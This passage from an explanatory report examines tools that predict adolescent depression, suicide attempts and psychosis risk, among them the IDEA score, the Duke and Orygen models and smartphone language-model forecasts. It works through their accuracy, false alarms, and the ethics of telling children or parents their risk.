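A larger λ shrinks the weights closer to zero, so that no answer gets a large weight based on little evidence. The team also tried five versions of the elastic net, a machine-learning method, and none ranked the adolescents better.

Papers about the score report two C-statistics for the Pelotas sample, 0.78 and 0.71. The higher figure is an overestimate because it comes from testing the equation on the same adolescents whose data were used to set its weights. To estimate the size of the error, the researchers used bootstrapping: they drew 1,000 random samples from these adolescents, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and refitted the equation in each. The overestimate averaged 0.067, and subtracting it from 0.78 gives 0.71, the fairer figure. For ordinary logistic regression, which has no penalty, the C-statistic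 was 0.79, and subtracting an overestimate of 0.098 gives 0.69. The penalty therefore slightly lowered the uncorrected figure but probably made the equation's predictions slightly better.

### Results in other countries

The C-statistic was 0.59 in Britain, 0.62 in Nigeria, 0.63 in both New Zealand and the United States, 0.69 in a second Brazilian sample and 0.73 in Nepal. Most of these results are weak, since random guessing would give 0.5. Nepal's figure is the highest, but it comes from only 126 people, many of them former child soldiers, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.62 to 0.83.

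These tests were somewhat unfair to the score because they relied on existing studies, which often lacked the right questions. The British data had nothing on family relationships, and the Nigerian data matched only seven of the 11 predictors. The British children were also only 12 when they answered.

Xu and colleagues tested the score on a still younger group, American children aged 9 to 11, and got 0.61 for depression two years later. Refitting the weights to the American data raised the figure to 0.76, but fewer than 70 children had become depressed, so overfitting may account for part of the improvement. It was also uncertain which children had become depressed, because the children's own answers identified 68 new cases and their parents' answers 52, with only three children on both lists. Xu and colleagues conclude that the score would be of limited use in a clinic and is better suited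 to research, where there are enough data to refit it.

### Following high-risk and low-risk pupils for three years

A fairer test required asking new adolescents the original questions and then following them over time. Kieling, Buchweitz and colleagues (2021) describe setting up such a test in *The Identifying Depression Early in Adolescence Risk Stratified Cohort (IDEA-RiSCo)*. In 2018 and 2019 they screened 7,720 pupils aged 14 to 16 in 101 state schools in Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city much larger than Pelotas. They then recruited 50 pupils with very high scores and 50 with very low scores. Half of each group were girls. Psychiatrists who did not know the scores confirmed that none of the 100 had ever had depression.

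*Predicting the incidence of depression in adolescence using a sociodemographic risk score* (Piccin, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2025) reports what had happened to the participants by 2022.

| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 50 | 50 |
| Completed the final interview | 45 | 43 |
| Average predicted risk | 8.0% | 1.3% |
| Developed depression | 14 (31%) | 5 (12%) |
| Did not develop depression | 31 (69%) | 38 (88%) |

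The high-risk adolescents became depressed 2.68 times as often as the others, so the score does help predict depression. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the confidence interval runs from 1.05, which is almost no difference, to 6.79. Of the adolescents labelled high risk, 69% did not develop depression during the study.

The 31% applies only to pupils who seemed well at the start. To enter either group, a pupil had to score 6 or less on a questionnaire about depressive symptoms, but the average among all pupils screened was 9.5. Many pupils with a high risk score would have scored too high on the questionnaire to qualify.

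The label also depended on sex, because "high risk" meant scoring in the top tenth for one's own sex in Pelotas. That required a predicted risk of at least 8.39% for girls but only 3.37% for boys. Separate cut-offs made sense for a study that wanted equal numbers of boys and girls, but a school that copied them would warn boys at levels of risk for which it would not warn girls. Kieling and colleagues describe the cut-offs as arbitrary and say that their clinical relevance still needs testing.

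### What "8%" would have told a pupil

Observed depression was about four times the predicted rate in the high-risk group and about nine times in the low-risk group. Chance alone is unlikely to explain these differences. In the high-risk group, 14 of 45 people had depression, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 46%, but is very unlikely to be as low as the predicted 8%.

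Part of the gap arises because the two studies counted depression differently. In Pelotas, the psychologists asked about the previous two weeks, so the score estimates the chance of being depressed at the time of an interview at 18. The Porto Alegre psychiatrists counted any episode during the three years of follow-up. A girl who was depressed at 16 but well at 18 would therefore count as a case in Porto Alegre but not in Pelotas. Piccin and colleagues suggest other reasons, including life in a bigger city, the rise in teenage depression since the Pelotas data were collected, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which began midway through the follow-up.

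A pupil told "you have an 8% risk of depression" would almost certainly have taken it to mean her chance of becoming depressed in the next few years. For pupils like her, that chance turned out to be nearly one in three. A pupil told 1.3% would have been misled even more. A percentage is safe to quote only if it is quoted with the event and period it refers to, and if someone has recently checked it against similar children in the same place.

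Statisticians can often correct this by shifting every prediction up together. A shift large enough to turn 8.0% into 31% would turn 1.3% into about 6%, which is still below the observed 12%. However, five cases are too few to show whether that difference is real.

### Why comparing extremes flatters the score

The study left out everyone between the 20th and the 90th percentile, about 70% of the Pelotas scale. Telling the top tenth from the bottom fifth is much easier than telling apart pupils with middling scores, who account for most comparisons in a real school. Piccin and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that calculating a C-statistic or running a full calibration analysis on such a sample could lead to biased conclusions.

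Most of the future cases are also in the missing middle group. If 1,000 pupils were spread along the scale as in Pelotas, 100 would be at high risk, 200 at low risk and 700 in the middle. If 20% of the middle group became depressed, roughly halfway between the two observed rates, there would be 140 cases in that group, compared with 31 in the high-risk group and 23 in the low-risk group. A school that helped only the high-risk group would reach 16% of the pupils who were going to become depressed.

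### Adding blood tests and brain scans

The same adolescents had given blood and had a brain scan at the start. In *Combining neurobiological markers and a sociodemographic risk score to predict adolescent depression*, Zajkowska, Nikkheslat and colleagues (2026) added eight of those measurements to the questionnaire score, which raised the AUC from 0.715 to 0.889. Four measured proteins involved in inflammation, and one measured the balance between two chemicals thought to protect or damage nerve cells. The other three measured the response of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, to fearful, sad and angry faces.

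That increase is probably much too large. The researchers fitted and tested the combined equation on the same 73 adolescents, of whom 17 became depressed, or about two cases for each of its nine predictors. The Pelotas model had six cases per predictor, and correcting it by bootstrapping still lowered the result by 0.07 with penalised regression and by 0.10 with ordinary regression. Zajkowska and colleagues used ordinary logistic regression and report no such correction. Some weights had unexpected signs; for example, higher levels of the inflammatory protein TNF-α went with less depression, contrary to earlier research. The sample also consisted of extreme groups, for which the team's earlier paper had advised against using this kind of statistic.

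A simpler analysis in the same paper deserves more trust. The researchers gave one point for each marker on the unfavourable side of the group's median and classed four or more points as high risk. They used earlier research to decide which side was unfavourable. Because they did not choose the points to fit the outcome, overfitting was less likely.

| Questionnaire score | Biological score | Adolescents | Developed depression |
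|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 25 | 11 (44%) |
| Low | High | 19 | 5 (26%) |
| High | Low | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Low | Low | 18 | 0 |

Even among people who were high on both scores, more than half stayed free of depression. None of the 18 people in the bottom row developed it, but with so few people, the true risk could still be as high as about 15%.

Brain scans are too expensive for routine screening, so Zajkowska and colleagues propose giving everyone the questionnaire and reserving biological tests for those at higher risk. This would save money, but the most interesting finding is that five of the 17 cases had a low questionnaire score and a high biological one, and none of those five would have had a blood test under this plan.

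### How a result can reveal a child's answers

Of the 45 high-risk adolescents Piccin and colleagues followed, 34 (76%) had reported severe maltreatment, 10 had reported probable maltreatment and one had reported none. All 43 adolescents in the low-risk group had reported no maltreatment.

So a parent who sees "high risk" can make a good guess at what the child said. In Pelotas, about 30% of the adolescents had reported some form of maltreatment. A parent who knew nothing else might start with a 30% estimate that their own child had done so, and based on the Porto Alegre numbers, the label would raise that estimate to 98%. Keeping the questionnaire confidential does not help, because the parent can infer from the label what the child probably said. In the worst case, the child had reported being maltreated by that same parent.

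A lower threshold would reveal less about abuse, since more pupils would cross it without reporting any. Leaving out the maltreatment question would reveal even less, but would presumably make the score less accurate. A service could also give the result only to the adolescent, but an invitation to a prevention programme would still reveal it, as SmartCHANGE's referral message does.

Parents may feel accused even when they have done nothing wrong. In *Detection of risk for future depression among adolescents*, the British interview study, some professionals expected parents to see a high score as a judgement of their parenting, and one parent worried about how a child's answers on maltreatment would reflect on them. Several health and school workers were reluctant to ask about abuse at all, because an answer could oblige them to start child protection procedures. One respondent who worked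 with pupils liked the tool because staff would learn about pupils' home lives from it, which suggests that some schools would value the answers more than the prediction.

Kieling and colleagues interviewed eight adolescents whom the study had found to have depression, and some said they had wondered whether to answer the school questionnaire truthfully, even though they were answering researchers. A pupil who expects her mother to see the result has more reason to hide abuse, and a pupil who wants counselling has a reason to exaggerate. The equation's weights come from answers given in a long-running study, so the score may be less accurate when the answers have consequences at home.

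### What people in four countries wanted from the score

Kohrt, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *No prediction without prevention*, interviewed 241 people in Brazil, Nepal, Nigeria and Britain between December 2018 and January 2020, and showed them a mock-up of an online calculator. Participants could type in invented answers, and everyone saw both a high-risk and a low-risk result, whatever they had entered. Nobody received a real score, so the interviews record what people expected to feel and do if they received one.

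Only 23 of the 241 participants were adolescents, all in Brazil or Nepal. The researchers did not recruit any in Nigeria or Britain because of concerns about using the calculator directly with young people, and the British paper cites ethical restrictions. The caution is understandable, but as a result, all the opinions in two of the four countries about what teenagers can cope with came from adults. The separate British study uses the same 60 British interviews, so the two papers do not independently support each other.

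Kohrt and colleagues group what people wanted into three conditions. The tool should be understandable, confidential and actionable.

Many participants at first thought the calculator would show whether someone was depressed now, even though they had agreed to an interview of an hour or more about risk prediction. A teenager glancing at a phone is likely to make the same mistake. Some also feared that a low-risk result would sound like a guarantee against depression. Participants asked for simple pictures of probability and for a trained person to explain the result.

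Most adolescents said that young people would answer honestly only if the information were kept confidential from teachers, friends, universities and future employers, and 44 participants said that private health insurers should never have it. Participants disagreed about who should receive the result. Most wanted it to go to the adolescent, but some in Nigeria and Nepal wanted the adolescent to get help without learning the risk level. Seven adolescents in Nepal preferred that only parents and teachers be told, hoping that these adults would then treat them more kindly, while a few people in Nepal expected parents to think less of a high-risk child. Social workers and health staff in Nepal and Nigeria said they would have to report maltreatment to the authorities, so the information could not be kept completely confidential.

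The strongest demand was that the score be **actionable**. Forty-three participants said that telling a family about high risk without offering prevention could do more harm than saying nothing. Health workers and policymakers in all four countries said that no proven prevention services existed where they worked. Many also insisted that money for prevention should not come out of treatment budgets.

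The British participants were still mostly in favour. They saw schools as the best place for the questionnaire, but described teachers as overworked and untrained for it. A smaller number objected that the tool could deepen inequality by singling out children from certain backgrounds. This concern has some basis, because the equation includes skin colour, so two pupils whose other answers are identical can get different scores. Piccin and colleagues say they adjusted for fairness only by balancing the sexes.

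### No prediction without prevention

The title of Kohrt and colleagues' paper is also a rule for using the score: adolescents should be told they are at risk only if they can be offered something that lowers that risk. A Nepali policymaker made the same point, saying, "If you don't have the solution, you should not see the problem."

In trials so far, psychological programmes to prevent depression in adolescents have had weak results. Kohrt and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, which found "a sobering lack of effect" from programmes given to all adolescents. Programmes for selected adolescents have done better, and Piccin and colleagues use this to argue for a risk score. But many of those programmes chose young people who already had symptoms, whereas the IDEA score is meant to find them earlier. Few trials have chosen adolescents by risk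 factors alone. A review of 40 school programmes found five, and a later review found six among 14 trials in adolescents. Most of the six used a parent's depression as the only risk factor, and only one showed a benefit.

If a programme did work, using the score to offer it only to high-risk adolescents would lower the cost of preventing each case, but would miss most of the cases the programme could prevent. If it prevented a fifth of cases, about 16 high-risk adolescents, whose rate of depression is 31%, would have to take part to prevent one case, compared with about 43 low-risk adolescents. In the imaginary school of 1,000, treating only the 100 high-risk pupils would prevent about six cases, while treating everyone would prevent about 39.

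A trial in Spanish adults gives some reason to think that telling people their risk need not frighten them. Kohrt and colleagues report that patients' anxiety fell over 18 months when family doctors assessed their risk of depression and offered help to prevent it. Because the patients got the prediction and the help together, the result supports the rule but can't show what a prediction does alone.

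The best objection to the rule is that services rarely appear before someone has shown a need for them. If nobody may measure risk until prevention exists, governments can keep claiming that there is no demand. Participants in Nepal and Nigeria made a similar point when they discussed giving officials combined figures to identify the schools or regions with the most young people at risk.

Kohrt and colleagues recommend the idea, provided that no individual learns a score. This condition answers most of the objection, because the harm that the rule guards against comes from telling a particular child or family their risk, which a district average does not reveal. However, the equation's percentages are too low to plan with. The average predicted risk among the pupils screened in Porto Alegre was 5.3%, so a planner who trusted it would have prepared for 53 cases per 1,000 pupils, but even in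 the low-risk group 12% (120 per 1,000) became depressed.

Planners may not need the equation to decide where to put services. Kohrt and colleagues suggest that existing surveys of school dropout, fighting, drug use and maltreatment could guide that decision, and those counts are useful without a forecast of depression. An anonymous survey would also give pupils less reason to lie about abuse at home, but nobody could then find and protect those who reported it.

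## Models that forecast mental illness and suicide attempts years ahead

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study in the United States enrolled 11,864 children aged 9 and 10 and has followed them into their teens. Two teams have trained models on its records, using far more information than the 11 answers behind the IDEA score. One, at Duke University, predicts whether a child's mental health will get much worse within a year. The other, at Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation, predicts a first suicide attempt within four years among children who already have suicidal thoughts.

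The published results cover how accurate these predictions are, not how they affect families. The closest evidence on their effects comes from psychiatric clinics that already tell some young people they are at "clinical high risk for psychosis".

### Duke's one-year forecast

The Duke Predictive Model of Adolescent Mental Health (Duke-PMA) is a neural network that forecasts the p-factor, a single score for psychological distress across problems such as anxiety, depression and bad behaviour. Dolan (2025), in *Artificial intelligence predicts adolescent mental health risk before symptoms emerge*, says researchers used this score to sort children into four groups, from no risk to high risk. They then trained the network to predict which group each child would be in a year later, using questionnaires that the children and their parents had filled in.

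The team built one version that relies on current symptoms and another that leaves them out and looks for possible causes.

| | Symptom version | Possible-causes version |
|---|---|---|
| Main information | Current symptoms | Sleep, family conflict, stressful events, family history of mental illness |
| Horizon | One year | One year |
| Reported score | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The symptom version makes the easier prediction. Elliot Hill, one of the developers, explains in Duke University's *AI Model Predicts Risks and Potential Causes of Adolescent Mental Illness* that it is not hard to predict that a child with many symptoms now will be ill in a year. A parent or doctor might have guessed the same. The other version is less accurate, but it could find children whose symptoms are still mild and identify something to work on.

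The Duke release calls the symptom version "84% accurate", but this is probably an AUC of 0.84 rather than the share of predictions that are right. Neither measure gives the PPV. Suppose 50 of 1,000 children move into the highest-risk group within a year. A model with an AUC of 0.84 might have a sensitivity and specificity of about 76% each. It would then flag 38 of those 50 children and 228 of the other 950, giving a PPV of 14%.

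In the American Hospital Association's *The New Model Predicting Teen Mental Health Risks*, Jonathan Posner, the psychiatrist who led the study, gives a much more impressive example, in which a paediatrician learns that a seemingly stable 14-year-old has an 80% or 90% chance of developing a psychiatric illness within a year. A few children with extreme scores might have a risk that high, but most flagged children probably would not. The model also predicts a high score on a distress scale, not a diagnosis.

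Poor sleep was the strongest predictor, ahead of childhood adversity and family history. Family conflict and low parental monitoring were also important. The sleep finding is encouraging because doctors have good treatments for sleep problems, and the developers hope to test whether better sleep improves the mental health of high-risk children. But Matthew Engelhard, another of the developers, warns in the Duke release that the model does not prove that poor sleep causes the higher risk. Poor sleep is also a common symptom of depression and anxiety, so even the version of the model that leaves out symptoms may partly be detecting an illness that has already begun.

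Brain scans did not improve the predictions. This is another reason to doubt the large gain in the small Brazilian study that added brain scans and blood tests to the IDEA score, although the two studies used different measurements.

### From the waiting room to the doctor

The Duke team wants families to answer the questions on a tablet in a clinic's waiting room. The doctor would receive the child's predicted risk and the factors behind it before the appointment. The questions take about half an hour, and the team is trying to cut that to ten minutes. Posner would like to use the tool in schools too, but he does not want to identify a high-risk child when there is nowhere to send them. In a clinic, a medical team is at least already involved.

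Engelhard told Gim, who covered the project for Duke's newspaper *The Chronicle*, that the information would stay between patients and their care providers. That keeps a teenager's answers from her school, but it may not keep them from her family. She may not report fights with her father if he is sitting next to her. If the doctor later names family conflict as a main reason for her high score, her father may guess what she wrote, as a parent could with the IDEA score.

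The team plans to use a $15 million federal grant to enrol 2,000 adolescents from rural clinics in North Carolina, Minnesota and North Dakota. It will give them detailed psychiatric evaluations a year after making its predictions. The team should then be able to measure the model's positive predictive value (PPV), rather than guess it, by counting how many flagged adolescents became ill. But the study is observational, so it cannot show whether acting on a prediction prevents illness.

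### Orygen's model of first suicide attempts

Nguyen, Dwyer and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of First Suicide Attempts in Early Adolescence*, studied a much smaller group of 660 ABCD children who had suicidal thoughts at 9 or 10 but had never attempted suicide. Over the next four years, 83 of them (12.6%) made a first attempt.

The researchers started with 187 facts about each child, including family income, psychiatric symptoms, cognitive test results and brain measurements. They trained the model on children from 14 research sites and tested it on children from seven others. Testing at separate sites guards against overfitting better than the test of the IDEA score's biological version did. As in the Duke study, brain imaging did not help, and the team left it out of the final model.

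At the seven test sites, the model had an AUC of 0.75, a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 69%. It was well calibrated, with an average gap of about three percentage points between predicted and observed risk. The team reports that the model was unbiased across racial groups and sexes.

The most important predictors included being a girl, previous self-harm, access to means of suicide, anxiety, impulsivity and the severity of the suicidal thoughts. Parental income and past treatment were also predictive. Nguyen and colleagues describe most predictors as modifiable and suggest targeting them in treatment. Restricting access to dangerous medicines is sensible in any case, but the model, like Duke's, cannot show that reducing a child's social anxiety would prevent an attempt.

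The team wants to use the model to identify children who may need more intensive help before a first suicide attempt. In Orygen's *New AI model can predict children at highest risk* (2026), lead author Josh Nguyen says that half of suicide deaths occur at the first attempt, so a service that waits for an attempt will be too late for many. He also says that current methods of predicting who will act on suicidal thoughts are only slightly better than chance.

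### How many warnings would be wrong

The PPV depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is the share of the group who attempt suicide:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With the Orygen figures, this gives:

PPV = (0.65 × 0.126) ÷ [(0.65 × 0.126) + (0.31 × 0.874)] = 23%

This matches the PPV that Nguyen and colleagues report. If the model performed equally well on all 660 children, the numbers would be:

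| | Attempted suicide | Did not attempt suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 179 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 29 | 398 | 427 |
| Total | 83 | 577 | 660 |

Of the 233 flagged children, 179 (77%) would not attempt suicide during the four years. Some might attempt it later, since most of the children were only about 14 when the follow-up ended. The model would miss 29 of the 83 children who made an attempt, or about one in three.

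The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 50% to 80%, so there could be about 115 to 288 false alarms among these children.

The model does separate higher from lower risk. About 23% of flagged children would attempt suicide, compared with 7% of the others, or about one in 15. That rate among unflagged children is far too high for a clinic to treat them as safe.

These figures also apply only to children who already have suicidal thoughts. If a school used a test with the same sensitivity and specificity on all its pupils, and 2% went on to attempt suicide, the PPV would be 4%, or about 23 false alarms for every correct warning. The actual model might do better or worse in a school, because severity of suicidal thoughts is one of its predictors and most pupils would have none.

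### Telling the child, a parent or only a clinician

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the children who are flagged. If they get extra appointments and a plan for what to do in a crisis, three false alarms for each correct warning may be reasonable, because the wrongly flagged children also have suicidal thoughts and could benefit from the help. The same error rate would be much harder to justify if a flag led to a hospital stay.

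There is little reason to tell a ten-year-old that a model predicts she is likely to attempt suicide. She cannot do much with the prediction, it is probably wrong, and she may remember it the next time she feels hopeless. A clinician can ask about her thoughts and offer help without mentioning the prediction.

A parent can do more, especially by locking up medicines or weapons. But that advice makes sense for the parents of all 660 children. A clinic that gave it only to the parents of flagged children would leave out the parents of the 29 whom the model would miss. Some parents may react badly to a score or contribute to problems at home, so a clinician needs to know something about the family before sharing it.

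Giving the result only to a clinician avoids most of these dangers and fits the proposed use of deciding who needs more intensive help. But a busy clinician might still discharge a child because of a low score, and a family may notice that their child is getting extra appointments. The safest arrangement would be to offer basic help to every child with suicidal thoughts and use the score only to decide who gets more.

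### The "high risk for psychosis" label

People with psychosis lose touch with reality, for example by hearing voices or holding false beliefs that nobody can talk them out of. In the 1990s, researchers in Australia began trying to identify people at risk before their first episode. Clinics now use a structured interview to look for three patterns: milder or less frequent versions of psychotic symptoms, very brief psychotic episodes, and a family or personal vulnerability combined with a decline in everyday functioning. This interview is usually for people already seeking help, whereas the Duke questionnaire could be given to every child at a clinic.

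*Transition to Psychosis in Individuals at Clinical High Risk* (Salazar De Pablo, Radua and colleagues, 2023) combined 130 studies of 9,222 people who met the criteria for clinical high risk of psychosis. Their average age was 20.

| Time since identification | Developed psychosis |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 9% |
| 1 year | 15% |
| 2 years | 19% |
| 3 years | 25% |
| More than 4 years | 28% |

The label's PPV over three years is therefore 25%, close to that of the suicide model. Results differed widely between studies, and estimates have changed over time. *A Clinical Perspective on Multidimensional Assessment of Clinical High-Risk States for Psychosis* cites an earlier analysis of 27 studies that put the three-year risk at 36%. A clinician who relied on that figure would have overstated the risk by today's estimate.

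Many of the people who do not develop psychosis continue to have mild psychotic symptoms, depression, anxiety, or difficulties with friends, school or work. Many of them need help anyway, which weakens the complaint that the label is a false alarm for three in four. But they might be able to get that help without a label about psychosis.

### Why psychiatrists disputed the diagnosis

The risk of psychosis nearly became an official diagnosis in DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. According to *Values and DSM-5*, the group responsible for psychotic disorders first proposed a "psychosis risk syndrome". Critics called it premature and confusing. People who met the criteria already had symptoms that needed treatment, so it seemed strange to name their diagnosis after a possible future illness. The proposal later became "attenuated psychosis syndrome",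 which describes a person's current mild symptoms.

After the name changed, opponents still worried about poor prediction, false positives, stigma and unnecessary antipsychotic drugs. The manual's editors compromised by putting the syndrome in Section III, among conditions that need more research, and it stayed there in the revised edition, DSM-5-TR.

Researchers have also not fully established how much the label adds. *Discriminative validity of Clinical High-Risk Status for Psychosis among help-seekers* reports that people who meet the criteria develop psychosis far more often than the general population, but that few researchers have studied what happens to help-seekers who do not meet them. Clinics need to know how these two groups compare, because everyone they see is seeking help.

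### What people felt after hearing the result

In *Emotional and stigma-related experiences relative to being told one is at risk*, Woodberry, Powers and colleagues (2021) interviewed 54 young people before and after a clinician told them they were at risk of psychosis. The participants came from clinics in Boston and Maine and had an average age of 18. The two interviews were an average of 19 days apart.

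Participants reported less negative emotion after the conversation than before it. This was equally true of the 24 who had not previously heard that they were at risk and the 30 who had. But positive emotions did not increase, and negative emotions remained stronger than positive ones. About two-thirds thought it better not to tell other people, both before the conversation (69%) and after it (67%).

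Their answers to open questions were more divided. Thirty of the 54 gave only positive answers about how it felt to get the result, but 31 gave only negative answers about how it would affect the way they saw themselves or others saw them. One participant was glad to "have a word for it" but feared that people would put them in the "crazy category".

The conversation may not have caused the fall in distress. The study had no comparison group of people who were not told about their risk, and distress fell more when the interviews were further apart, so symptoms may have eased with time or treatment. Some participants had also never heard or suspected that they were at risk, so at the first interview they could only imagine how they would feel. The study does suggest that a careful conversation at a specialist clinic does not usually make people feel much worse in the first few weeks, but we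 cannot infer from it what effect a phone message would have.

### Harm from the label and harm from the symptoms

A teenager who hears whispers may feel ashamed long before anyone mentions psychosis. Yang, Grivel and colleagues (2025) tried to separate that shame from the effect of the label in *Parsing stigma's relationship with the psychosocial functioning of youth*. They asked matching questions about people's "symptoms and experiences" and about being told of the risk. The main analysis covered 113 people aged 12 to 35 who knew or believed they were at risk, typically less than a month after a clinic had identified them.

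| Average score | About symptoms | About the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shame (3 to 12) | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Secrecy (0 to 5) | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Unfair treatment (5 to 25) | 10.0 | 9.7 |

Participants felt more shame about their symptoms but kept the label more secret. The difference in unfair treatment was small enough to be chance.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether stigma about symptoms or about the label was linked to self-esteem, quality of life and loss of friends or other support. After allowing for how severe the symptoms were, they found nine statistically significant links, eight of which involved stigma about symptoms. Seven of those eight linked stigma to worse outcomes. In the eighth, people who kept their symptoms secret were more satisfied with their health, perhaps because secrecy protected some of them from bullying. The only significant link with the label was that people who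 reported unfair treatment because of it had lower self-esteem.

For these patients, the symptoms seem to be a larger source of shame and isolation than the label. But the study measured everything at one time, so it cannot show what caused what. People with low self-esteem may notice more unfair treatment, for example. The label was also new, and its effects on friendships, school or work may take years to appear. People who agree to attend a specialist clinic may mind the label less than those who stay away. Both studies recruited from the same Boston and Maine clinics and shared several researchers, so their results are not fully independent.

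### The case for telling patients

Clinicians who favour telling patients argue that people need to know about their own health to make decisions about it. A patient cannot properly agree to treatment for a psychosis risk if nobody tells her about it. Woodberry and colleagues also cite earlier interviews in which young people were grateful for the information or relieved to have a name for experiences that already frightened them.

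Not telling people about their risk does not always spare them worry. Of the 24 participants in the Woodberry study who had not heard that they were at risk, eight already thought they were, and four of those believed they already had psychosis or schizophrenia. An honest conversation could replace such beliefs with less frightening ones. A clinician can tell a frightened 17-year-old that she does not have psychosis and that about three in four people in her position do not develop it within three years.

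The benefit also depends on treatment. Woodberry and colleagues cite a trial in which cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, reduced the risk of a psychotic episode, at least in the short term. Zhang, McConnell and colleagues (2022) are less confident. In *A principle‐based framework for disclosing a psychosis risk diagnosis*, they describe a lack of high-quality evidence for treatments. In *Predicting risk of psychosis in primary care*, a British interview study about a tool for family doctors, most participants wanted effective treatment to come with any prediction, as did many of those interviewed about the IDEA score.

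Woodberry and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask young people what they think the result means about them and their future, then respond to those beliefs directly. This takes time and training, and a paediatrician with the five or ten minutes that Posner describes would struggle to do it.

The evidence that risk labels can bring relief applies least to children who seem well. Patients at psychosis clinics already had troubling experiences, which the label helped some of them understand. A child who feels fine when a questionnaire puts her in a high-risk group has no such experiences to explain, so she would get little of that relief, and any shame she felt would come from the prediction itself.

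## Smartphone data, short-term mood prediction and alerts to parents

In September 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can predict from a teenager's smartphone data that a depressed mood will emerge within days. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026), the team is developing an app that would respond to such a prediction by nudging the teenager towards more positive thoughts. A forecast for the next few days may be out of date before a family can get an appointment, whereas the IDEA score and the Duke and Orygen models predict one to four years ahead, which leaves time to arrange one.

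### From typing to a forecast

The Columbia work uses passive sensing, which collects data from a phone or wearable without the user having to do anything. The data can include movement, sleep, typing and contact with other people. *In their own words*, a set of case studies of what adolescents typed before going into hospital for suicide-related reasons, describes a shift in research from predicting who is at risk to predicting when. Repeated phone surveys have shown that suicidal thoughts can rise and fall within a single day. Clinicians can't use Orygen's four-year prediction to identify the weeks when a patient is most at risk.

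Frequent surveys can also track those changes, but they are a burden to answer. A phone keeps recording even when its owner doesn't want to answer questions.

Researchers still need some survey answers to train a model to recognize bad days. *Neural sensitivity to peer rejection predicts depressive symptoms and daily mood* describes a typical arrangement. At noon each day, an app called EARS asked adolescents to rate how they had felt over the last day, from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). In the background, it recorded what they typed in every application, including messages, social media and web searches. Researchers can use records like these to test whether a model can predict a girl's mood rating on Friday from what she typed from Monday to Wednesday.

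Older methods mostly count words. *Adolescent Social Communication Through Smartphones* (2023) analysed 22,152 messages that 30 adolescents aged 11 to 15 sent over a month. When their mood was lower, they wrote more about themselves and focused more on the present. Adolescents with lower moods also tended to use fewer positive words.

A program that counts words may record "killing" in "this homework is killing me" as a bad sign. A language model can use the rest of the sentence, and usually the surrounding conversation, to recognise a complaint about homework. Columbia reports that the language models did better than older algorithms. Isaac Treves, who led the study, argues that because AI can analyse typed text so quickly, an app could deliver help in time to prevent a depressive episode.

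Teenagers' language is hard to interpret. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (2026), Bloom, Treves and colleagues searched for phrases about suicide in more than six million entries typed by two groups at elevated risk, with 208 and 211 participants. Participants with current suicidal thoughts used such language more often. But when people read the flagged entries, they found that most did not express a serious, current wish to die. Some were jokes, exaggeration or messages supporting someone else, so an app that sent an alert for every such phrase would sometimes send one about a teenager who was comforting a friend.

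### Finding bad days rather than unhappy teenagers

A model can score well on this task without being able to predict when anyone's mood will drop. For example, a group of 100 teenagers might include 20 who are in a low mood on 60% of days and 80 who are in a low mood on 5% of days. On an average day, 12 of the first group and 4 of the second would feel low. A model could simply identify the 20 unhappy teenagers from their writing and flag them every day.

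The model would catch 12 of the 16 low moods (75% sensitivity) and wrongly flag 8 of the 84 teenagers who feel fine (90% specificity). Its AUC would be about 0.83, close to the score of Duke's symptom version. Yet it would send the same 20 teenagers the same warning every morning, and they already know that they are often unhappy. To show that a model can time its warnings, researchers have to test whether it can tell each teenager's bad days from their good ones.

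This requires knowing what is normal for each person. For example, an article from AAU, an association of American research universities, reports that teenagers whose mood was generally lower sent more words on particularly rough days. Someone else might send fewer on such days.

The same signal can have opposite meanings in different groups. *Smartphone data may not reliably predict depression risk in diverse groups*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes a 2024 study of adults in which heavier phone use in the morning was associated with a lower risk of depression at ages 18 to 25 but a higher risk at 65 to 74. Moving around more was generally associated with lower risk, but it was associated with higher risk among people who had low incomes, were on disability or had no health insurance. This may be because some of them were travelling between jobs or appointments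 rather than seeing friends.

### What daily predictions do to false alarms

SmartCHANGE and the IDEA score assess a child once or at long intervals. A mood model could make a new prediction every morning, so it would have more chances to be wrong.

Suppose an app makes a prediction on 200 mornings, and on 20 of them a depressed mood follows within three days. With an invented sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 80%, the results for this one teenager would be:

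| | Low mood follows | No low mood follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 15 | 36 | 51 |
| No warning | 5 | 144 | 149 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The PPV is 15 ÷ 51, or 29%, which is slightly better than that of Orygen's suicide model. But the app would send a warning about every four days, and a false one every five or six. A parent would probably have stopped reading the warnings by the second month.

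Asking people directly can work well over a similar period. Harvard FAS's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026) reports that a team led by the psychologist Matthew Nock surveyed high-risk adults and adolescents on their phones and predicted 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened. That figure is a sensitivity, the share of attempts that were predicted, so it does not show how many warnings were false. The result still weakens the argument that a service has to read everything a teenager types, at least for patients willing to answer questions.

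*Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention*, an August 2026 review, concludes that existing research has not shown language models to be ready for real-time decisions in services for adolescents. Many studies only analyze old records, and many group together suicidal thoughts, intentions and actions, which call for different responses. Wrongly predicting a bad mood does less damage than a wrong prediction about suicide, but the Columbia team's planned app would still have to pass a test of live predictions about teenagers the model has not seen before.

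### Why a phone is more revealing than a questionnaire

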